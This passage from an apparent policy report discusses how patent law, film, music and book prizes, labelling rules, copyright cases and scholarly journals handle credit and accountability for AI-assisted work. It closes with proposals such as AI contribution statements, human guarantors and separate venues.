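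Masanka suggests that such an invention may belong to the public. Any company could then manufacture the three molecules once their structures were known. Secrecy would protect a manufacturing process, but not a pill that competitors can buy and analyse. The chemist's employer would still have some protection, because US law generally gives a new drug five years before generic manufacturers can apply to copy it, even without a patent.

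She could also do more work on the molecules and patent an improvement that is clearly hers. This may be good research, but it resembles the advice to add human analysis to an AI-written paper so that somebody qualifies as its author. If the original three molecules are already the best drugs, a slightly different fourth may have little value beyond making a patent possible.

### Keeping proof of conception

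An applicant rarely has to prove conception to the Patent Office. It usually becomes an issue years later, when a competitor accused of infringement challenges the patent. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects challengers to argue that no person ever had a complete idea of the invention.

Saving every prompt will not necessarily help prove inventorship. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks a model for a mechanism that resists rotation during installation. That prompt describes a goal rather than a solution, even if it is precisely timestamped. The article recommends that the inventor write a dated statement describing the solution and admitting what the AI contributed. Someone who chose among generated options should also keep the rejected ones and record why they were rejected. The chemist's notes on why she passed over 97 molecules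 could be better evidence than the three successful tests.

A ruling from April 2026 made it riskier to get the inventors on a patent wrong. Fortress Iron had developed a cable railing with help from two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, but left both off its patents. It later conceded that they were joint inventors and added one. The other, Hua-Ping Huang, had left his job without a forwarding address. The law allows a court to correct a list of inventors only after giving notice to everyone concerned. Because nobody could find Huang, the Federal Circuit held the patents invalid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026).

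Fortress Iron asked for a rehearing in May. The *Fortress Petition* (2026) argues that the ruling gives every contributor a "de facto kill switch", even those who signed away their rights long ago.

The case did not involve AI, but it matters to teams that use AI, which may be unable to establish which engineer turned a model's suggestion into a finished idea. Poor records do not automatically invalidate a patent. IPWatchdog notes that courts presume patents valid and require clear and convincing evidence to overturn them, so a challenger may also be unable to prove its case from a record too thin to identify the inventor. Prospective buyers and licensees do not have to presume that a patent is valid. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should price doubt about who invented something as a separate risk.

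No court had ruled on the 2025 guidance by mid-November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's summary of a Nixon Peabody legal alert, and the guidance does not bind judges. The law firm warns that one claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, including claims that people did conceive. This goes further than *Fortress Iron*, where a person was missing from the list of inventors, and a court may well prefer to invalidate only the claim without a human inventor.

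### Whether the rule should change

The case for patents on machine-made inventions is stronger than the case for copyright in machine-made pictures, because a molecule suggested by a chatbot may need years of expensive trials before anyone can sell it, and competitors can then copy it cheaply. A company that fears losing the patent might abandon a good drug. How often this happens is unknown, and the risk is easy to exaggerate, because a company willing to pay for trials normally employs chemists who have worked on the molecule and could qualify as inventors.

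Applicants also have a reason to overstate the human role. An examiner rejects every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor, but presumes that an applicant who names herself is telling the truth. If she swears falsely that she is the inventor, she may face no consequences unless the patent ends up in court. Journals create the same incentive when they penalise authors for admitting to a large AI contribution, but the incentive can be stronger for patents because a patent can be worth billions.

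Naming AI systems as inventors would not solve this by itself. The law firm Volpe Koenig points out that if courts accepted an AI system as a joint inventor under the present Act, every patent that omitted it would contain an uncorrectable error, since the Act does not allow a machine to be added. That is a good reason for judges to leave the definition of an inventor alone, though Congress could avoid the problem by changing the Act. A machine also has no use for the reward, so a person or company would still have to own the patent, and lawmakers would have to choose between the user, the developer and the owner of the computer.

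The strongest reason for caution is that a patent restricts everyone else, including a chemist who finds the same molecule independently and may not sell it. If a single prompt were enough to make someone an inventor, a company could file claims on thousands of molecules and leave the testing to others. The German wording carries some of this risk, because "caused the AI to generate the invention" could describe anyone who typed a request.

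A narrower change would solve most of the problem. Congress could treat a person as the inventor if she identifies a machine's output as a solution, shows by experiment that it works, and states in the application what the machine did. The chemist could then be truthful about the machine's role and still patent her three molecules, but not the 97 she never tested. Examiners would still have to refuse molecules that any chemist could have obtained by asking the same model the same obvious question. As models improve, this rule may exclude more inventions than the requirement of a human inventor does.

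## Credit, labels and liability in publishing, music and film

Patent offices and courts settle who owns a work. Prize juries have to decide whether to honour it, booksellers and streaming services decide how to describe it to customers, and publishers decide whether to risk printing it. Juries, sellers and publishers mostly rely on their own rules, set out in award regulations, union contracts and trademark licences.

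### An AI-made film at the Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences first mentioned generative AI in its Oscar rules for the 2026 ceremony. Under *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, such tools "neither help nor harm the chances" of a nomination, and voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative work.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), approved on 1 May, is firmer than the previous year's rules. A performance qualifies for an acting award only if a human demonstrably gave it and consented to its use, and screenplays must be human-authored. The Academy may also ask producers how they used AI and who did the creative work. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* pointed out that the rules bar only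 wholly AI-generated acting and writing, and expected AI use to be no obstacle in categories such as animated feature.

That last prediction failed in November, when the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences kept the science fiction film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* out of the animated feature category. Generative AI made every image in the film, but Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that the director, Zack London, wrote the script, human actors performed the voices, and about 31 people worked on it, by London's account for 60 hours a week over a year. The Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists 38 films.

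The Academy's definition of animation emphasises human involvement in creating movement and bringing characters to life, and the committee reportedly found too little of it in the film (El Khyat, 2026, *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*). The May rules on AI did not decide the case. The producer, Edward Saatchi, argues that AI was a creative tool and intends to appeal. London calls it a new form of computer-generated imagery.

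London's comparison has some merit, since software already works out how hair and cloth move in ordinary computer animation. But animators still decide how a character walks, and the category honours that skill. The involvement of 31 people is good evidence that humans made the film, but much weaker evidence that they animated it. The producers have also entered it for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects, so the exclusion rules out only one kind of credit. Deciding eligibility category by category seems better than asking whether a whole film is "AI".

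Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, note that the Academy leaves voters to judge whether people drove a film's creative direction. This is hard to check, because voters see the finished film and the publicity, and neither shows who did what. The Manchester Animation Festival will avoid such judgements by banning generative AI films from its 2027 call for entries, according to Lang (2026), in *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards ‘In Waves’*. A ban is simpler to state, but the festival will still depend on entrants to admit what they used.

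### Music and book prizes

In 2023 the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, adopted a rule similar to the Oscars'. Only human creators can win, and their contribution must be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song with an AI-generated vocal can therefore compete for songwriting if a person wrote it, but not for vocal performance. In February 2025 the Beatles won best rock performance for "Now and Then", for which engineers had used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old demo tape. The award fits the rule because the software recovered a human performance rather than generating one.

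Book prizes have been stricter about AI and have handled it worse. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified story collections by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because their covers included AI-generated images. Neither author had designed her cover. Their publisher, Quentin Wilson, complained that the organisers had changed the rules in August, after publishers had commissioned the covers. The organisers could have asked for new covers instead of disqualifying the books over something unrelated to the writing.

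In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association proposed that authors competing for its Nebula Awards disclose any use of large language models, leaving voters to decide whether it mattered. After members objected, the association replaced the proposal within days with a ban on work written wholly or partly by such a model. Authors must still disclose any use during the writing, and any disclosed use now disqualifies the work. A novelist who admits asking a chatbot for ten possible planet names is therefore disqualified, while one who hides that it wrote a chapter may escape the ban.

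### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won its first AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike. The rules dealt with the fear that a studio could generate a rough script, call it source material and hire a writer cheaply to fix it, because a Hollywood writer who adapts existing material usually gets a lesser credit and less money than one who writes an original script.

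Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, AI output was neither literary material nor source material, so a writer who was given an AI draft kept the same credit and pay as one working without it. The company had to tell the writer that AI had produced the draft. Writers could use AI if the company agreed, but the company could not require it.

This is a well-designed labour rule because it removes the studio's reason to cheat, but it gives a poor record of who did what. The audience sees "written by" and a name, though a machine may have supplied the plot. Scholarly journals have the opposite problem because their disclosure rules aim for an accurate record but leave authors to bear the disadvantages of disclosure.

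### Labels for readers and listeners

Amazon requires people who use its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. It counts text as AI-generated even if the author edited it heavily, but an author who wrote the text and used AI to refine it does not have to declare this. Amazon does not show these declarations on the book's page.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. An author registers a book, signs a licence confirming that a person wrote the text, and may then print the mark on the cover. Authors may use spelling and grammar checkers. The Guild doesn't test the text, but it owns the mark and can act against someone who misuses it.

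Here is how the edited, joint and generated cases would come out if they were novels:

| Novel | Amazon's self-publishing service | "Human Authored" mark | Nebula Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: the author wrote it and a language model polished it | Nothing to declare | Yes if the tool only corrected errors, doubtful if it reworded sentences | Ineligible |
| Joint: a model drafted it from the author's plan, and the author revised it | Must declare | No | Ineligible |
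| Generated: one instruction | Must declare | No | Ineligible |

Labels that disclose AI use depend on people who have a reason to keep quiet, whereas human-made labels are claimed by people who want them. Anyone who claims one dishonestly has to sign a false statement. The drawback is that buyers may come to suspect every book without a human-made label, including those by authors who have never heard of the scheme. In Britain, Ganley (2026), in *CEO Blog*, argues on behalf of the Society of Authors for common standards across publishing, which would at least spare authors from working out a different threshold for each outlet.

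Music services have less choice about labelling, because so much of what they receive is synthetic. In mid-2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown gathered over a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its page described it as a synthetic project. That September, Spotify announced that it would show AI credits supplied by labels and distributors, with separate credits for vocals, instruments and production. Deezer, a French rival, uses its own detector and tags albums that contain AI-generated tracks. Spotify's credits give more detail than Deezer's tags but depend on honest disclosure, whereas Deezer can tag music whose AI use was not disclosed.

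Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, announced a University Press Charter in the second week of November 2026. According to the Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026), signatories commit to putting quality and integrity above volume, keeping human judgement at the centre of AI, and supporting fair recognition for work such as peer review. It puts their number at 108 publishers from 26 countries. The Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026) gives 138 from 31, and says that the founders invite signatories to demonstrate the steps they have taken.

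The commitment to put quality above volume may matter most, since a publisher paid per article profits from the surge in submissions. But the announcements include no threshold for AI use and no penalty, and readers cannot tell from a press's name on the list how any particular book was written.

### Labelling law

In the European Union some labels are compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus, the amending law passed that summer, gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The businesses that use these systems have two further duties:

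- They must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that could pass for real people, places or events. For plainly artistic or fictional works, they may do this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.
- They must disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

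The exception for text sensibly gives more weight to who is accountable for a text than to whether AI generated it. A journal that published the joint paper would need no label under the Act, because its authors and editors answer for the content. Someone who posted the generated paper on a company website without reading it would need a label if it dealt with a subject such as vaccine safety. The duty does not cover novels. Inquisitr follows the same logic voluntarily in a note at the end of its story about the film, which explains that the newsroom uses AI tools and that its editor-in-chief is responsible for what it publishes.

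Britain has no equivalent duty. The government asked about labelling in the consultation that covered computer-generated works, and said clear labels are useful to the public and the creative industries. But it has put off legislating, as it has with section 9(3).

### What labels do to judgement

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested the effect of labels on poetry in a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. They took poems by ten famous English-language poets and had ChatGPT 3.5 write others in the same styles, using the first ones it produced. In the first experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell the two kinds apart and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

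In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Some were told that a person had written the poems, some that AI had, and some were told nothing about who wrote them. Readers gave lower ratings when told that AI had written the poems, whether or not it was true. Readers who were told nothing tended to prefer the AI poems.

Most of these readers were not experts, and the machine's poems probably benefited from being simpler and easier to follow. A prize jury might choose differently. Still, the result agrees with the experiments on professors and news articles described earlier, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. A jury could score the entries before reading AI declarations, as reviewers could with declarations about language help.

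Labels can still be fair. Someone who buys a memoir wants it to come from a person who lived through the events, and would feel cheated if it didn't, even if it were better written. But the evidence suggests that a label that reads only "made with AI" harms books lightly edited with AI as well as those generated by it. A label describing how AI was used would do less harm.

### Plagiarism and infringement

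Universities, publishers and professional bodies punish plagiarism, the uncredited use of someone's words or ideas, under their own rules. Courts deal with infringement, the copying of protected expression without permission or a legal exception. Restating a colleague's theory without credit is only plagiarism. A website that posts an entire new novel without permission but credits the author commits infringement, not plagiarism.

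AI makes plagiarism and copyright infringement easier to commit by accident. A model may reproduce a paragraph from its training data, and the user, who has never seen the original, may publish it. In a plagiarism case, most universities would ask whether the user was careless. Copyright law is stricter, because an innocent copier is still liable in the US and Britain, though innocence can reduce what they pay. US courts may award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

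### Who answers for copied output

The copyright owner of a copied passage can normally sue both the author who submitted it and the publisher that printed it. Publishing contracts then usually shift the cost to the author, who has guaranteed that the work doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Two university presses state that authors keep this responsibility when they use AI. UC Press' *AI Guidelines* make authors "responsible and legally accountable" for their content, and the University of Illinois Press' *AI Policy* makes them solely accountable for the entire work.

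A press that has paid damages may be unable to recover them from a historian on a modest salary. Authors should be wary of guaranteeing text they did not write. Plagiarism software is an inexpensive way to check the AI-drafted parts, and it catches word-for-word copying but not close paraphrase.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court considered whether the AI company must pay too. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the model stored the lyrics, that storing them was copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, but the court found the prompts so simple that OpenAI's choice of training data and model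 design had determined the output.

Under this reasoning, the answer could be different when a user works hard to extract a text, or asks for "something very like" a particular song. The judgment was also a first-instance one, open to appeal. A week earlier the English High Court, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, had held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. The models and the evidence differed, but the two courts plainly disagreed about what a model contains.

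The Munich ruling gives rights holders someone else to sue, but it does not remove a publisher's own liability. Several AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, promise to cover the cost of infringement claims against their business customers, provided the customer did not switch off the safety filters or try to infringe. Personal accounts generally don't include this promise, so a freelance novelist using one carries more of the risk than a large publisher.

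### Training on copyrighted work

American judges reached different conclusions about training in 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a court found that copying legal summaries to build a competing research tool was not fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. A third judge, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, ruled for Meta but suggested that authors might win with better evidence that AI-written books were damaging their sales. EU law allows commercial text mining unless the owner has opted out, but the Munich judgment limits that permission.

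Payments so far have depended largely on how companies obtained the books. Authors also object that a model can draw on their work without anyone learning their names. Copyright helps very little with that, because it does not cover ideas and fair use does not require crediting the source. In the Munich case, GEMA won on copying but lost its claim that ChatGPT had wronged songwriters by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

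Money may also go to the publisher instead of the author. Scholars often sign their copyright over to a publisher, which can then sell access to their articles without asking them. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced such a deal with Microsoft in 2024, worth over $10 million in its first year. Academics earn little from articles in any case and depend on citations for promotion. If a chatbot uses an article to answer a question without naming it, the author loses a citation even though the publisher has been paid. The AAUP, the American professors' association, argues that these deals bring modest sums to journals and presses while helping to enrich AI companies far more. It wants journals and presses to commit to publishing human-authored work.

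Creators' organisations have started to write their own terms. The Society of Authors' *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (2026) calls the October charter a "small step" towards defining responsible AI in the creative industries. In *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, Albanese (2026) quotes the society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, as saying that the groups had acted "in the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments".

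A court order making AI companies pay for every book they train on would not help a scholar whose argument appears, reworded, in someone else's article. Steven Miller's complaint about OpenAI's mathematics concerned this kind of reuse.

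## Choosing between redesigned rules and case-by-case adjustment

Journals, prize juries and patent offices have mostly dealt with AI through case-by-case adjustments. They keep their existing rules and add a clause, an exception or a ruling whenever something goes wrong. After JAMA received a flood of AI-written letters and opinion articles, its editors banned authors from using AI to draft them. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association wrote a disclosure rule for its Nebula Awards and replaced it within days.

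In principled reform, the rule-maker first decides what the rules are for, then rebuilds them together to serve those purposes. Mohseni (2026) does this for research in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. Mohseni treats lasting, shared human understanding in the service of human ends as one indispensable aim of science, and derives from it a two-part test for handing a task to AI. First, scientists must collectively remain able to explain, defend and contest the results, and keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

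The edited paper would pass this test, and so would the joint paper if its researchers understand the analysis. The generated paper would fail, because the AI system chose the question and no person decided what the answer meant. Mohseni designed the test to hold even if AI outperforms human researchers. Clauses that respond to a particular weakness of AI, such as invented references, may become unnecessary as models improve.

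### The case for reform

Authorship rules work only if some person has earned the credit. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, lists only the company as author. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity named the employees who had prompted the system and checked the proof. According to its post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Hurshman and colleagues (2025) see a similar problem in ordinary AI-drafted papers and conclude that journals should either recognise this way of writing as legitimate or fundamentally revise the criteria for authorship.

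People also have reasons to conceal what AI did. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026 poster) blames this partly on journals, which ban AI authors without offering another way to record AI's contribution. Another reason is the credit-blame asymmetry: people who use AI can get less credit for good work but still take the blame for bad work. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes them as "losing on both sides". *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to tell colleagues for fear of seeming lazy. A clause in one journal's policy can do little about this, because a writer's reputation also depends on colleagues and employers.

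Case-by-case adjustment has also left journals with different disclosure rules. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) finds that these rules are inconsistent even about the purpose of disclosure. *Who Gets Credit for a Scientific Paper?* (2026), a summary of proposals by editors from Nature, JAMA and PLOS, reports that 42% of leading academic institutions lack clear rules on authorship.

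Caparelli Piochi adds that "the window is closing": AI systems that do research on their own are not yet routine contributors, but today's muddle will be hard to undo once it becomes convention. After this autumn's results in mathematics, "not yet routine" already looks dated. This makes the problem more urgent, but also shows how quickly a carefully planned scheme can fall behind.

### The case for adjustment

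One of the main arguments for adjusting rules gradually is that AI tools change quickly. In 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that existing law was adequate for AI. Its officials apply an old test, whether a person contributed enough expression, to tools that did not exist when Congress wrote the statute. If Congress had instead listed the kinds of prompt that qualify, the list would have become obsolete once users could edit an image step by step in plain English. However, applicants may wait years for an answer, and Jason Allen still appears to be waiting.

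Many of the underlying principles also seem to work. Resnik and colleagues find that scientists who use AI research agents have three main duties as authors: to oversee the agents, to disclose accurately what they contributed, and to answer questions from other scientists and the public. None of these requires a new idea of authorship. In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists, Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) likewise write that the most urgent need is to make authors' existing responsibilities effective. The Clay Mathematics Institute also maintains that the principles behind its prize rules remain valid.

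Local rules can also serve as experiments, as ICML's two reviewing policies do. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges mathematical organisations not to wait for one another, and small journals and conferences can decide and change quickly. But organisations learn little from an experiment unless someone measures the result. Yan and colleagues want journals to assess new policies by outcomes such as the burden of disclosure, the accuracy of peer review and disparities in access before adopting them widely.

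A mistaken general rule does more damage and lasts longer than a mistaken decision about a single case. CRediT shows how hard a shared standard is to change. In *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), who are members of the committee that maintains it, acknowledge that the roles need updating, partly because of AI, but the current version still dates from 2015. Revising it would take coordination and resources that are currently unavailable, and frequent changes would make it less useful across disciplines. The Nebula organisers could correct their mistake in a week because they alone controlled the rule.

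The risk of adopting a wrong rule is therefore a stronger reason for caution in legislatures and standards bodies than in journals, whose editors can change a policy quickly. But adjustment can be very slow. According to figures Mirończuk cites, the share of published papers disclosing AI use rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43% two years later.

### Contribution statements that record the AI's part

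A published list of what each person did could also list what the machine did. Braun (2026), in *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, proposes a framework for this called CRediT-AI. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, a summary from Braun's research institute, authors would specify where AI had shaped human contributions, while people would remain responsible for the scientific claims. A statement along these lines for the joint paper might look like this:

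| Role | What the researchers did | What the AI system did | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Chose the question | Nothing | All authors |
| Investigation | Gathered the data | Nothing | Author A |
| Formal analysis | Chose which of four analyses to report | Designed all four and wrote the code | Author B |
| Validation | Recalculated the main estimates with separate code | Nothing | Author B |
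| Writing, original draft | Nothing | Drafted every section | All authors |
| Writing, review and editing | Rewrote the discussion and revised the rest | Nothing | All authors |

The edited paper would need only one entry in the AI column, for language editing. An honest statement for the generated paper would put all the research and writing in that column, and nobody could truthfully fill in the last column.

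Caparelli Piochi would grade AI's role as tool, assistant, collaborator or autonomous discoverer. Papers in the two highest grades would have to include a section on the system used, what it contributed, how people validated the work and the known limitations. Named people would also take responsibility for particular parts. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its result, the authors would be responsible for the checks they designed and carried out, much as scientists already are when they use complicated instruments.

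The poster is less convincing on major discoveries. It would give people authorship of a major discovery made by an autonomous system, just as investigators who build a telescope can win prizes for what is observed with it. But someone who typed one instruction has built nothing, and is more like a person who booked an hour on the telescope.

Some work needs finer detail than a list of roles. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), written for information theorists, suggests describing AI's part component by component where the components are distinct. If AI supplied one lemma, an intermediate result used to prove a theorem, the lemma remains AI-assisted however carefully people check it. The complete theorem can still be marked as analytically verified, but only if every lemma it relies on has been checked. This usefully separates the origin of an idea from the reasons for trusting it.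 *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that researchers also keep a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped.

At least one author has already published a frank statement of how AI contributed to a paper. Bronder (2026) is the only listed author on *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* and accepts responsibility for the paper. According to the statement, one AI system was the "research architect" and also drafted and revised the text, while other systems verified the statistics and criticised the drafts. Bronder acknowledges these systems as full research participants but not as authors.

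The main objection is that few authors are likely to be so candid or precise. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined the AI-use statements of 160 papers and found that most named no model and presented AI as a helper. Some statements mentioned only a broad area, such as "research development". Only 24 papers reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Contribution statements are also less common than their prominence suggests. Hosseini and colleagues report that only 22.5% of research articles, preprints and conference papers with available full text used CRediT in 2024, nine years after its introduction.

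Fixed columns would reduce the vagueness, because an author who used AI for formal analysis but left that row empty would have made a specific false statement. A journal could add the columns without waiting for anyone to revise the 14 roles. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reached no conclusion on how to represent AI, partly because an author who uses a tool may just be making the contribution with it. Separate columns would let journals record AI use without settling whether the AI was a contributor.

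The columns might also reduce the trust that researchers lose by disclosing their use of AI. In an experiment that Mirończuk cites, 402 American laypeople trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. Nobody told them how the researcher had checked the output. Readers who can see the checking may react differently, although the experiment did not test this.

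### One human guarantor

A journal could also stop asking who wrote a paper and instead require one identifiable person to guarantee it and face professional penalties if the guarantee fails. Schuklenk, the strongest recent advocate of this approach, credits it to JAMA's late Drummond Rennie and colleagues, who proposed accountable guarantors well before generative AI. Schuklenk compares ignoring who wrote the text with double-anonymised review, in which editors remove authors' names because they are irrelevant to the work's merits.

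One of the researchers could sign for the edited paper, and the team member who recalculated the estimates is the natural choice to sign for the joint paper. Someone who submits the generated paper unread can't vouch for it, but if that person had studied and checked it first, a journal with a guarantor rule could publish it. ICMJE's criteria would exclude it for lack of an author, so the proposal would make the most practical difference in this case.

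A signature alone is weak evidence that a guarantor understands the work. Ye describes people who remain formally responsible for judgements they cannot explain, and cites work on "moral crumple zones", in which blame falls on the nearest human even if that person had little control. Penalties would make some guarantors more careful, but an editor would still need a way to test their understanding, such as the examination that Payan and colleagues designed. At the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, an audience member suggested making authors defend their papers in public discussion. The moderator, Mark Glickman, warned that this could disadvantage less confident speakers, so a short private call with the editor seems fairer.

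A single guarantor is also impractical for the large collaborations that Levy describes. Mirończuk turns Levy's idea of local responsibility into a usable rule that each contributor must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part. The rule matters most when a researcher has based a choice of hypothesis, method or interpretation on AI output, which Mirończuk calls cognitive delegation. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, normally does not affect the author's judgement.

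The same task can be routine or cognitive delegation, depending on how the author uses the output. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and does not treat the list as complete, but it becomes cognitive delegation if the author relies on the list to determine which studies count.

Ye similarly proposes checkpoints, a few judgements for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome and take charge of any correction. A consortium could name a local guarantor for each judgement and one person to direct questions to the guarantors. This is more realistic than a single signature for a thousand authors, although it starts to resemble the last column of the contribution statement.

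### Separating credit from accountability

A more radical change would be for papers to state separately who found a result and who takes responsibility for it. Brian Earp and colleagues, to whom Schuklenk was replying, give reasons to think that generative AI will force scholars to break authorship into its parts. Levy considers a category of "authorship-lite" for people who made a significant contribution but cannot vouch for the whole paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes authorship from contributorship and provenance, and warns that leaving machines out of the record entirely could hide how a discovery happened.

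Kornai (2026) tries a version of this in *ClawXiv*, which describes an archive for research by people and AI systems working together. Kornai counts the paper's AI contributors as co-authors because of their substantive intellectual contributions, but is the only responsible author for every version and made all the final editorial decisions. Kornai concedes that no AI co-author controls its own cryptographic key or persists between sessions independently of its platform. In effect, the AI systems are credited in the byline while Kornai remains accountable for the paper.

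If journals listed credit and accountability separately, the edited paper's researchers would appear on both lists. The joint paper's researchers would share credit with the AI system but would alone be accountable. The generated paper would credit the AI system and list nobody as accountable, so a journal could reject it without deciding whether the AI deserved the credit.

Crediting an AI system as an author would mainly benefit the company that sells it, since the system has no career to advance. The people who checked its work would take the blame but little of the credit, which gives them a poor reason to sign. *What Makes Creation Human?* therefore argues that authorship must be tied to a person who can defend the work, respond to challenges and retract it if necessary.

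The best reply is to count checking as an achievement. Journals can print the lists, but only employers and funders can give them value. Ye would preserve credit for verifying claims, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility. Harlev wants mathematics departments to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and to weigh them heavily when hiring. If the researcher who found the flaw in an AI system's third analysis could get credit for it on her CV, she would have less to lose by naming the system.

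### Separate venues and registries

*Agents4Science* showed that a conference can collect AI-generated papers openly. *Project Rachel* (2025) goes further, proposing journals and preprint servers for AI-generated research, with their own review standards, citation practices and impact measures. It also calls for metadata that distinguishes human from AI authorship. *AICID* (2026) proposes a registry of unique identifiers for AI systems that do research, each linked to a human operator. These identifiers would let databases distinguish AI authors from human ones, whatever journals decide about bylines.

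Some editors are also interested in separate journals. On the August panel, Yulin Hswen of JAMA suggested a journal or subjournal for entirely human work, alongside others that allow AI help with language or programming, with none ranked above another. Jun Yan, who edits the Journal of Data Science, supported an experimental journal with no restrictions on AI. Others at the session thought such a journal might be more like curation than authorship, with editors mainly judging whether an AI system's output adds to knowledge.

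The generated paper would clearly belong in such a journal. The edited paper could go to a journal that allows language help, but not to one for entirely human work. The joint paper fits neither category well, because people chose the question and gathered the data while AI designed the analysis. Most research will probably come to look like the joint paper, and separate venues would then work only for the shrinking minority of papers made almost entirely by people or by AI.

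Dishonest authors would avoid a registry as readily as a separate venue. Supporters could answer that a registry need not depend on authors to report their use of AI. A company that sells a research agent could have it attach its identifier to every paper it produces. Authors could easily remove the identifier by pasting the text into a new file, but many people who now say nothing about AI have probably never decided to hide it, and an automatic label would identify their papers.

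### Publishing less and reviewing afterwards

Zaccagnino and colleagues argue that science would benefit from fewer, better-supported publications. They want institutions to reward quality and to let publication counts inform career decisions but not determine them. This would address a cause of the high volume of submissions, whereas caps and fees affect only the number that arrive. It would also help if publishers did not profit from volume. PLOS's *Redefining Publishing* (2026) explores models beyond the article and the fee authors pay to publish it.

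Other reformers would let people publish freely and sort the work later. Gubinelli (2026), in *A living scientific record*, observes that journals tie publication, review, selection and credit to a single event. Gubinelli argues for keeping results, reviews, comments, comparisons and simplified accounts linked in one record, with journals as one of several ways to select among them. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, argues that they are no longer needed, and Morris (2026), in *Let's stop writing papers…*, wants mathematicians to produce a wider range of work than journal papers.

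If anyone could publish before review, all three invented papers would appear immediately. Readers could attach their checks to the joint paper's analysis, and its authors could correct it without starting again. The generated paper would probably go unread and unreviewed, which is better than taking up three reviewers' time.

Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, objects to the goal of publishing less. An outsider who develops an interesting theory in a weekend with a chatbot may be wrong, but so may anyone else, and more publishing is not bad just because a repository struggles to cope with it. Hahnel would make the status of every contribution visible wherever it appears, reward replication and correction, and let authors use AI to check their work before they ask other people to check it.

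Publishing first and reviewing afterwards works well in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs and an unread wrong theorem does little harm. It works less well in medicine, where a patient may act on a false claim about a drug before anyone reviews it, and a newspaper may repeat the claim without mentioning that it is unreviewed. Reviewing afterwards also needs volunteers, who may prefer to comment on famous people's papers. A field could reasonably keep review before publication for work that affects treatment and drop it for work that a machine can check.

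### A procedure for rule-makers

An editor, registrar or legislator facing a new problem with AI can work through three questions.

1. Which function is failing? It may be credit, accountability, control over copying, or the selection of work worth reading. "AI wrote it" does not name a failure.
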